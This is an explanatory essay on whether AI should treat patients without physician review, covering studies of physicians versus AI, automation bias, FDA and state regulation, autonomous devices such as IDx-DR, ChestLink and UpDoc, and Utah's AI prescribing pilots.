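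Two of the four authors stand to gain if regulators and hospitals accept the argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Vinay Prasad, a physician who finds the essay's claim plausible, replies on his website that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. Even if he is right, the conflict of interest is a reason to check the claim against studies the authors weren't involved in.

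A more serious objection is that few of the studies involved patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that the claim "remains unproven" for this reason. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in clinics, but he blames the lack of testing on missing rules for regulation, liability and payment. Ranji says in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that in past efforts to improve hospitals, doctors often got better at whatever the hospital measured without their patients doing any better. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult found the same thing.

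### People and programs working together

The claim about teams rests mainly on one meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was.

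At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, and nearly all of them predate capable chatbots, because Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. Emanuel and his coauthors are inconsistent about the age of evidence. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that they dismiss another meta-analysis, which found no clear advantage for AI over physicians, because 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. They could fairly answer that people's reactions to advice change more slowly than models do. But MIT Sloan reports that combinations did better on tasks that involve creating something, and writing a treatment plan is closer to that than to picking one of two labels.

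Comparing a team with the better of its two members is also a demanding standard. A doctor working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than a doctor alone, which is what most patients have now.

The first randomized trials of chatbots had mixed results. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who could use GPT-4 were not significantly better at diagnosis than physicians with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, according to epocrates, while the physicians using it had 76%. A year later the same group found that GPT-4 improved physicians' plans for managing patients, and that physicians who had it did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

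The experiment linked to NOHARM is a better guide to current practice. Wu and colleagues gave each of 101 physicians six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, and the gap between those who used it and those who didn't was larger still. But the assisted physicians scored below many AI systems working alone. They typically had fewer than two exchanges with the chatbot per case, and they often left out good suggestions it had made.

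The physicians also proposed appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed, which suggests that a person can still contribute when the AI performs better overall. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added the AI's valuable recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outperformed both the physicians' and the AI's. This is a best case because it assumes that the physicians could tell which recommendations were valuable.

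### A benchmark built from clinical guidance

In November 2026 a team from Google Research published a larger test, which also allows a three-way comparison. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) starts from 436 articles in *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work doctors use to look up how to diagnose and treat a condition.

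A Gemini model first converts each article into lists of alternative diagnoses, tests and complications, plus a decision tree for treatment with a branch for each kind of patient. The tree for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, has one branch for unstable patients, who get an electric shock to restore the rhythm, and another for stable patients, who get drugs to slow the heart and prevent clots. Fixed rules and further model checks then correct the tree against the article.

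The model then writes two to four imaginary patients for each branch or list item, with exact vital signs and test results. The article's recommendation becomes the answer key. If a check finds that the patient doesn't fit the branch or that the text reveals the answer, the model tries again, up to five times. This produced 32,621 usable scenarios, from which the team drew a main benchmark of 3,200 and a set of 200 for physicians. No specialist wrote or audited the scenarios one by one.

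Because the method is automatic, the team could also test what happens when guidance changes. One patient is a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The older American guidance recommended drugs only at a risk of 10% or more, so he would have got advice on diet and exercise. The new threshold is 7.5%, so he should now get a drug as well. All seven models did worse with an outdated article than with no article.

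A second Gemini model grades each plan on a four-point scale. Plans that score 4, which Bergamaschi and colleagues call *adherent*, match the guidance or are acceptable alternatives. Plans that score 3 are suboptimal but safe, and those that score 2 have a significant fault but no immediate risk of severe harm. A plan scores 1, a *major deviation*, if it contains a forbidden treatment or an unsafe dose, or misses a life-threatening sign.

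To calibrate the grader, physicians reviewed AI plans for the 200 cases alongside the answer key and the uncalibrated grader's verdicts, which they confirmed or corrected. The team then adjusted the grader's instructions and added ten invented examples. The final version matched the physicians' scores on 178 of the 200 plans (89%).

That figure is probably too high, because the physicians saw a verdict before giving their own and the team measured agreement on the same cases it had used for the adjustments. Physicians found fault with 42 of the AI plans, and the grader passed 13 of those as adherent, so its sensitivity to faulty plans was 69%. Nobody checked the grader on plans written by physicians.

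Nine primary care physicians, with a median of 11 years' experience, split the 200 cases among themselves. For each case, the physician wrote a plan using ordinary reference works but no AI. The physician could then revise that plan after seeing one from Gemini 3 Flash, which had searched the web and merged four drafts. The figures for AI alone come from the calibration data.

| Who wrote the plan | Adherent plans, of 200 | Share | Major deviations |
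|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 101 | 50.5% | 4 |
| Physician after seeing the AI's plan | 140 | 70.0% | 2 |
| AI alone | 163 | 81.5% | 1 |

The physicians themselves rated 158 of the AI's plans as adherent, so the grader's leniency doesn't explain the AI's lead. The physicians would have scored higher if they had copied the AI's plan every time. At face value, this is what Emanuel and his coauthors predict.

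The AI's advice still helped far more often than it hurt, raising the physician's score in 51 cases and lowering it in 6. The gain was greatest in cases that normally go to a specialist, where the share of adherent plans doubled from 30% to 60%. In ordinary clinic cases, the share rose from 61% to 74%. The physicians could also recognise bad advice. In one case, the AI recommended starting hormone tablets at once for a woman with every sign of an underactive thyroid. The physician refused to start them before the blood results were back, but added a blood test that the AI had suggested and the original plan had lacked. The revised plan was better than both the physician's original plan and the AI's.

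Bergamaschi and colleagues warn against treating the study as a contest. More than half of the cases fell outside routine primary care, and the grading, like HealthBench's, rewards thorough writing. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. Google paid for the study, and its Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and marked the answers.

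The physicians were also editing their own plans rather than checking the AI's, and people are reluctant to discard what they have just written. A physician who starts from the AI's plan and looks for faults might finish much closer to 81.5%, or above it. The counts of the most dangerous errors were four, two and one, and differences that small could easily be chance.

### Accepting wrong advice

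Physicians who start from the AI's answer tend to accept it without checking it properly. This tendency, called *automation bias*, is the opposite of algorithm aversion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

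These were specialists looking at the evidence itself, so a busy generalist reading a summary is unlikely to be more resistant.

Aversion and automation bias call for opposite remedies. Physicians who are told to trust the AI more will overturn fewer of its good decisions but also let more bad ones through. Reviewers need to be able to tell good decisions from bad ones. At Penda's clinics, the officers rejected most of the tool's unsafe advice but often misjudged when to follow the tool.

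Teamwork between physicians and AI can still be useful despite both biases. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) cites randomized trials in which AI made the reading of medical images more accurate. Emanuel and his coauthors exempt radiology from their argument because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians there.

### Letting the AI ask and the physician approve

Google has tested an arrangement closer to real supervision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history but may not give personal medical advice. A second agent checks every message before it is sent and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation. AMIE then drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A physician later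 reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Because this is prior review, AMIE has no deployment authority.

The researchers compared AMIE with 20 early-career primary care physicians and with a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restrictions as AMIE. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios with AMIE and with each group. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history.

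| After the physician's review | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message to the patient approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The comparison is biased in AMIE's favor, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors learn to test possible diagnoses as they take a history, but the doctors in this study had no training in interviewing by text while keeping their conclusions to themselves.

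Review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If that held in practice, one physician could handle about 1.7 times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.6). That would help a clinic with a long waiting list, but the gain is modest compared with what a system that needed no approval could achieve. The reviewers also found the work tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

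Unexpectedly, the reviewers' edits worsened AMIE's list of diagnoses in 13 of the 60 scenarios and improved it in 4, according to independent physicians who compared the list before and after. Reviewers helped more when early-career physicians had taken the history, improving their diagnoses in 12 scenarios. Part of this difference arises because an already good list is easier to worsen than to improve.

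Edits had more mixed effects on the rest of the plan, tending to worsen AMIE's choice of tests but improve its follow-up arrangements. Reviewers also reliably corrected AMIE's factual errors. In one case, AMIE had overlooked pain in the upper right of the abdomen and so treated an inflamed gallbladder as unlikely. Catching one such error may do more good than several clumsy edits do harm, but counting how many lists got better or worse doesn't measure this.

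### When review prevents more harm than it causes

Whether review helps depends on a balance that a short calculation can make exact. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of its decisions. The physician corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also overturns a share *o* of the correct decisions. An uncorrected AI error does harm *H* on average, and a wrongly overturned decision does harm *h*. Review reduces total harm if

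*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *o* × *h*.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI decides whether to raise the dose for 1,000 patients like the man on lisinopril. The physician corrects 40% of the AI's errors, a little below the rate for the very experienced radiologists, and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct decisions. An AI error, such as a higher dose for a man whose potassium is already high, counts as 5 units of harm. Overturning a correct decision usually means another month of high blood pressure and counts as 1 unit.

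| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the physician corrects | 40 | 8 |
| Correct decisions the physician overturns | 27 | 29 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 87 | 41 |
| Harm without review | 500 | 100 |
| Harm with review | 327 | 89 |

Physician review reduces both errors and harm when the AI is weaker. When the AI is better, review doubles the number of wrong decisions, as Emanuel would expect, but still slightly reduces harm because the errors it removes are worse than the ones it adds. A study of the better AI that counted only correct answers would therefore support removing the physician.

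With these numbers, review reduces the number of errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 7% of cases, but it reduces harm as long as the AI is wrong in more than about 1.5%. The second threshold depends on how alert the physician is. If reviewers of the better AI grow used to approving everything and correct only 20% of its errors, they prevent 20 units of harm and cause 29. The argument for using AI alone is therefore arithmetically sound, but the error rate at which it starts to apply depends on quantities that nobody has measured with patients.

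Whether review makes care safer also depends on what the reviewer can find out. In the Google studies, the physician worked from the same text as the AI, or from the AI's transcript. A commenter on Prasad's post argued that this explains why physicians add so little. Somebody has already checked that the facts of a test case are complete and true, so a reviewer can correct only the reasoning, which is the AI's strength. In a clinic, the facts are often wrong. A physician who remembers the scanned letter with the potassium result can correct an error that could not be found by reasoning from the AI's summary.

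A physician who has forty drafts to sign before lunch won't open the letter either. Review is worth its cost only if the reviewer has time, the full record and a way to reach the patient, which the physicians overseeing AMIE said they missed. Few clinics could afford that for every decision. If the system can tell which cases are doubtful, sending only those to a physician would make review affordable and raise *e* among the reviewed decisions.

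## How the law grants authority, and the narrow devices that have it

If a clinic's physicians review only the doubtful cases, the AI must handle the rest alone, and no clinic can authorize that by itself. In the United States, an AI that treats patients without a doctor's approval needs four things: authorization as a medical device from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a basis in state law for practising medicine or prescribing, a party liable for its mistakes, and a source of payment. Different institutions control these, and a successful clinical test doesn't secure any of them.

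### Passing the test without getting permission

Suppose a large trial has shown that the model in the blood-pressure example adjusts lisinopril as safely as doctors do, and the clinic now wants it to issue prescriptions.

Whether the developer needs FDA authorization depends on who reads the model's output. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that federal law doesn't count software as a device if it gives recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. In January 2026 the FDA also eased enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A model that only answers the doctor's questions may therefore need no authorization. If the same model sends prescriptions to a pharmacy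 by itself, the exclusion no longer applies because no professional reviews them. The trial would be strong evidence in an application, but the developer would still have to apply and wait for a decision.

State law is a separate obstacle because its rules on licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing assume that only licensed humans prescribe (Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*). Even an FDA-authorized model therefore couldn't write a valid prescription in its own name. Utah has relaxed these rules for a few companies, but each AI prescription is still issued under a physician's licence, and the state's agreements don't change the FDA's jurisdiction. Medical boards also have little guidance. In June 2026, a representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards told Utah's board that the federation's guidance treats AI as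 a tool that assists a clinician, and that it had written none for autonomous AI (Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

Suppose the man's potassium rises dangerously after the model doubles his dose. His doctor never saw the order, the clinic relied on the developer, and the developer's terms of service may disclaim responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raised this concern about Doctronic, whose terms disclaimed liability for its system. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, companies in the state's pilots may no longer disclaim liability broadly and must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure. Sheppard Mullin's lawyers consider the general question of malpractice by AI unsettled, and a clinical trial showing how rare such injuries are would not settle who is liable for them.

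Payment is the least developed of the four. American insurers mostly pay for services provided by licensed clinicians, so a dose change that no clinician made may leave the clinic with nothing to bill. A bill in Congress, H.R. 193, would order the health department to issue guidance on Medicare payment for certain items involving AI (Office of Rep. David Schweikert's *Congressman Introduces Bill That Would Allow AI To Replace Your Doctor*, 2025). People consulted by Utah's AI office asked it to examine reimbursement, liability and unlicensed practice, among other subjects (the office's slides, *Healthcare AI*). A company can charge patients directly, but then its product reaches only people who can pay.

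### One disease and one kind of photograph

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore. It was the first AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to diagnose a disease without a clinician also interpreting the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Doctors can treat it well if they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

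A staff member at a primary care office takes four photographs of the patient's retinas. One algorithm checks that the pictures are good enough and prompts the staff member to take new ones if they aren't. A second checks for signs of damage and combines them into a single result. The patient is either referred to an eye care professional or told to screen again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

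*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, so the trial's design matters. The developers locked the software before the study began, so they couldn't adjust it to the results. They had also discussed the thresholds with the FDA beforehand. An independent reading centre decided who had more than mild disease, using wider photographs and scans that the AI didn't have. Sensitivity here is the share of people with more than mild disease whom the AI referred, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it cleared.

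| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The AI referred 173 of the 198 people who had the disease and missed 25. It cleared 556 of the 621 people who didn't and referred the other 65 unnecessarily. The trial thus measured both the missed and the unnecessary escalations of a very simple system.

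Specificity was comfortably above its threshold, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below its threshold, so the true figure could be a little under 85%. The reading centre also couldn't grade 40 participants. If the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. However, it found all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. In older studies that used the same standard, ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%.

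The consequences of an error are also limited. An unnecessary referral sends the patient to a specialist, who finds nothing to treat. A missed case usually delays detection by a year, provided the patient returns for the next screening, and the disease tends to progress slowly. Many of these patients would otherwise not be examined at all.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory image set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop mainly to three differences. In the new trial, the reading centre had a wider view of the retina than the AI had, the people taking the AI's photographs had four hours of training instead of a career in eye photography, and the researchers enrolled patients as they came.

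IDx-DR also doesn't detect anything outside its task. Six trial participants had a sign of possible glaucoma, another eye disease, that it didn't flag, and about two of them probably had the disease, though the trial wasn't designed to measure this. Someone who hears "negative" may well think a doctor has checked their eyes.

The FDA created a new category of device for the system, *retinal diagnostic software*, according to its *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*. The trial also gave the maker a standard for later versions. In 2022 the agency cleared an updated version after a retest on the original trial's data showed a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, according to a record kept by Innolitics, a firm that helps companies with FDA submissions. Retesting is much cheaper than running a new trial, but a developer who keeps reusing the same images may end up with software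 that works better on those images than on others.

The other permissions were easier to get. The system makes referrals, not prescriptions, so it doesn't need a state to recognise it as a prescriber. Since 2021, the US has had a billing code for autonomous analysis of retinal photographs.

### Normal chest X-rays

Radiologists spend much of their time confirming that chest X-rays are normal. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, picks out the X-rays it can classify as normal with high confidence, reports them without a radiologist, and leaves the rest on the radiologist's list. A CE mark shows that a device meets European requirements, and ChestLink was the first product of its kind to receive one for autonomous use. AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit* reported that Sectra, a larger imaging company, expected to complete its purchase of Oxipit in March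 2026.

In a study of 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region, ChestLink cleared 120 of 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the examinations (AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). Its sensitivity for the 1,100 abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, far higher than that of the hospitals' radiology reports, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. The comparison favors the software, which only has to avoid classifying an abnormal X-ray as normal, while a radiologist has to find what is wrong with it. ChestLink still cleared about ten abnormal X-rays, so roughly one in 13 of the 130 or so it cleared was abnormal, though many abnormalities on a chest X-ray are minor.

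In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test of a competing product, Annalise CXR. It read 63,083 X-rays at five British hospital sites over a year without affecting anyone's care. Expert reviewers found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05% of all X-rays, but that includes the 80% that the AI called abnormal and a radiologist would read anyway. For patients whose X-rays no radiologist will see, the relevant rate is the one among the 12,422 X-rays that the AI called normal, which was 0.25%, or about one in 400.

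British hospitals can't yet act on such results. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that British radiation rules require a human to sign the final report, so autonomous reporting is illegal however accurate it is. Patients also have a right under data protection law to opt out of significant decisions that a machine makes alone. A hospital can also withhold authority that a regulator has granted. In Norway, the Vestre Viken hospitals chose to have radiologists review ChestLink's reports at first, although, as Oxipit announced, its CE mark covers use without them.

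### Insulin doses within a doctor's plan

The most familiar devices that treat patients by themselves are automated insulin pumps, which read a glucose sensor and change the dose every few minutes. UpDoc, a phone app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, works more slowly, telling people with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to inject. A doctor first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target glucose level and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports readings and symptoms by voice or text, and the app uses the doctor's rule to calculate the next dose.

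UpDoc's makers promote it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. In September 2026 a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but no generative ones, meaning ones that compose text or images. The spokesperson probably didn't count UpDoc because its generative model doesn't make the medical decision.

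UpDoc had an easier route to market than IDx-DR. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The agency accepted that UpDoc was equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin system, and relied on software documentation and tests of whether people could use the app safely. It also approved specified future changes in advance, including a higher maximum dose, provided the dosing logic stays *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

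### Why the less capable systems have more authority

| Device | What it decides alone | What happens otherwise | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Whether photographs show more than mild retinopathy | An eye specialist examines the patient | Prospective trial with thresholds fixed in advance |
| ChestLink | Whether a chest X-ray is clearly normal | A radiologist reads it | Studies of past X-rays |
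| UpDoc | The next insulin dose, by a doctor's rule | The doctor's safety instructions apply | Software and usability tests, equivalence to an older device |

These devices have authority because their makers could specify in advance what they would do, how they might fail, and what would happen next. Even combined, they contain far less medical knowledge than the leading general models, and none could discuss chest pain without a language model attached. IDx-DR had the most thorough test. UpDoc had no clinical test of its own, and its authority rests mostly on limits the doctor sets and on arithmetic that anyone can check.

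A versatile model isn't necessarily better at a narrow task. According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dr. Hong compared four generative models that write chest X-ray reports. The share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67% across the models, and the share with invented findings ranged from 5% to 55%. Newer models may do much better, but a hospital would need figures for the exact model it planned to use.

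A developer could confine a general model to one disease and test it as Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR. If it passed, it should be given the same authority for that disease. This would still fall far short of autonomous patient management. A man with diabetes, high blood pressure and weak kidneys would need a separate device for each condition, and none of them would detect that a drug for one condition was making another worse. No one can run a trial for every combination of illnesses. The FDA is now looking for a way to evaluate software with a much wider range of tasks.

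### The FDA's proposal for general models

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed only years later.

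The paper proposes placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts, rising from giving information to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally acting alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, even though the software only gives advice. When software acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the risk of advice that tells a patient what to do.

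Evaluation would resemble a physician's training. A device would first undergo standardized tests in areas including medical knowledge, calculation, communication and safety. It would fail the safety tests if it sent everyone to the emergency department or if it sent too few people. Agents would also have to detect tool errors and stop for a human before taking an irreversible action. The tests would apply to the finished product, not the underlying model, which partly answers Bergman's complaint about the White House order.

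After these tests, the developer would confirm the results in one or more of five ways: testing the device on past patients' data, running it silently alongside normal care, testing it with actors as patients, having clinicians judge its work on real cases, or conducting a prospective study. Many of the studies of AMIE and o1 already used one of these methods. The paper doesn't require a prospective study in every case, so a developer might get authorization for some functions without one. The paper leaves open how much evidence would be needed for each part of the grid, which Covington's lawyers consider one of its main gaps.

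The most important idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this and argued for it at an FDA meeting in 2024. Its clients would save money on studies, but it is right that monitoring catches failures no study can predict. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has offered this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The FDA is already testing the idea in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real patients without prior authorization. MedTech Dive reports that one participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice.

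So far, the FDA has mostly asked questions about agents. It wants to know whether they need additional safeguards because they act autonomously over several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Bills in Congress and a programme for heart patients

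The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in the House that January, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA has cleared it. *A bill that could let AI prescribe drugs* (2025), from Schweikert's office, acknowledges that the bill doesn't specify which drugs it covers or whether a physician must review the prescriptions. By April 2026 the bill had no cosponsors and hadn't left committee (LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In June 2026, Schweikert proposed a version for military health care with the same two conditions (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*). Either measure would remove one federal obstacle, but an AI would still need FDA clearance and state authorization, and neither measure settles who is liable.

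A programme called ADVOCATE may do more to change the rules, because it will give the FDA a product to judge. The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) runs it, chose the teams in September 2026 and plans to spend $62.7 million over four years. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc, are building agents that look after people with heart failure between appointments, provide some care autonomously and call in the human team when necessary. The programme's aims include writing and changing prescriptions, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). This is much riskier than reporting a normal X-ray, because heart-failure drugs can damage the kidneys or lower blood pressure too far.

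The companies must apply for FDA authorization within 24 months of receiving their contracts, or around autumn 2028. UpDoc plans to keep the design of its insulin app, in which rules written by clinicians check every action the language model proposes. Stanford is building a second AI to supervise the agents. It will filter out unusual outputs, check them against rules, and send any cases still in doubt to a slower auditing agent. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in their health systems, and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins will evaluate the results independently. Kaiser will test the agents silently before running randomized trials. ARPA-H also wants the teams to help work out how insurers would pay. If the trials include patients whose treatment the agents change without prior review, they could provide some of the evidence that no study has yet produced.

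### Delayed duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. According to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The older device rules, under which ChestLink got its CE mark, still apply to medical AI, but hospitals will wait longer for requirements written specifically for AI.

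### Four models for the long term

At the June meeting of Utah's medical board, Zach Boyd, director of the state's AI office, presented four models for permanent regulation: collaborative practice, a licence like a physician's, a clinical trial framework, and lifecycle management. The slides label them hypotheses and describe each in a few words, so much of the case for and against them has to come from other sources. James Sutton, a board member, objected that the discussion had begun with how to do this rather than whether to do it.

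In *collaborative practice*, the AI works under a physician's oversight, much as nurse practitioners do in some states. This needs the least new law. A licensed person remains answerable, pharmacists know whom to call, and the physician can give the AI more freedom as it proves reliable. But unlike a nurse practitioner, an AI has no licence or career to lose, so all of the personal responsibility falls on the physician. Nash and colleagues doubt that the usual rule for imaging software, which makes the clinician responsible for every decision, can work when the software reports alone. A physician who oversees thousands of decisions a week is accountable for work she can't have read. If she oversees few enough to read them all, the arrangement is simply prior review.

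Under the *licence* model, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing authority would police it like any other practitioner. A licence could define what the AI may treat and require supervised practice before independence, and the state could revoke it. Penn LDI argues for this model by comparing Utah's company-by-company agreements to early American medicine, a chaotic market of unevenly trained practitioners until licensing and common standards for medical schools brought order. A licence could also help with payment. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, has written a *Clinical AI Services Act* that would make autonomous AI a new type of healthcare provider, with its own identification and state-funded reimbursement.

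Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to treating software as a professional, because no program takes on ethical duties and companies try to avoid the liability that licensed clinicians face. A state could meet part of this objection by making the company liable. Examinations are a harder problem, because they work for doctors partly because people who can pass them usually also have ordinary good sense, such as noticing that a letter is missing from the file. An AI can pass without having that sense. Every copy of a licensed AI is also the same, so one flaw reaches all its patients at once, and suspending the licence cuts them all off on the same day. It's also unclear whether the licence should carry over when the developer replaces the underlying model.

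A *clinical trial framework* would grant authority based on structured, monitored trials. This approach deals most directly with the missing evidence, since a trial can compare patients' outcomes, and it includes consent, independent oversight and rules for stopping early. IDx-DR shows that it can work with 900 participants when the task is to detect a disease in an image. A trial of broad patient management would need tens of thousands, and the AI model being tested might be two generations old by the time the results appeared. Regulators would then have to decide how much a new version could change before it needed another trial. A trial also doesn't make anyone liable afterwards or oblige an insurer to pay.

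*Lifecycle management* would keep the AI under supervision for as long as it is in use, with checks for harm to patients, for bias and for *drift*, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or medical practice change. Only continuous monitoring can find harms too rare for a trial to detect, and it suits software that its developer updates every few months. But the first patients bear a risk that a trial would have reduced, and monitoring works only if someone notices the harm. Nash and colleagues point out that people seldom report adverse events from medical devices, and that once radiologists stop reading the normal X-rays, the usual comparison of their reports is no longer possible. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has cleared. Utah's board would have to build a monitoring system almost from nothing, since its slides, *AI in Clinical Medicine*,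 list the lack of any standard way to report near misses, bias or injuries among the gaps in current regulation.

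## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Utah hasn't chosen between these models, but it already lets companies test AI that prescribes. In January 2026 Doctronic's AI began handling prescription renewals there, and in October another company's AI began choosing first prescriptions for acne. Hooper Lundy, a health-care law firm, describes Doctronic's pilot as the first in the country to authorize autonomous renewals. Seven months after the pilot's launch, the AI had a route to renewing prescriptions on its own, but a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

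### What the state waives

Utah can temporarily relax specific rules for a company through a regulatory mitigation agreement. The parties are the company, the state's Office of AI Policy, and the agency that would normally enforce those rules. According to National Law Review, the office signed earlier agreements with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and with Dentacor, for help in diagnosing dental conditions. Zach Boyd, the office's director, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that a company in any industry may apply if its product lacks a "good regulatory pathway" under current Utah law.

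Doctronic's contract is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. Under the contract, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce certain rules while Doctronic keeps to the terms, but the AI doesn't receive a licence. The division won't treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and it accepts the AI's procedures in place of some duties of a telehealth provider. It also won't take action against a physician whose name is on a renewal if she relied on the AI and never dealt with the patient, which might otherwise count as unprofessional conduct.

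Federal law, privacy law and the patient's right to sue all still apply. But in July, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. That removes the federal obstacle for now, though the agency could still decide to intervene.

In return for the waiver, Doctronic must report every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and what users complained about. It must also tell the office about any harm it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

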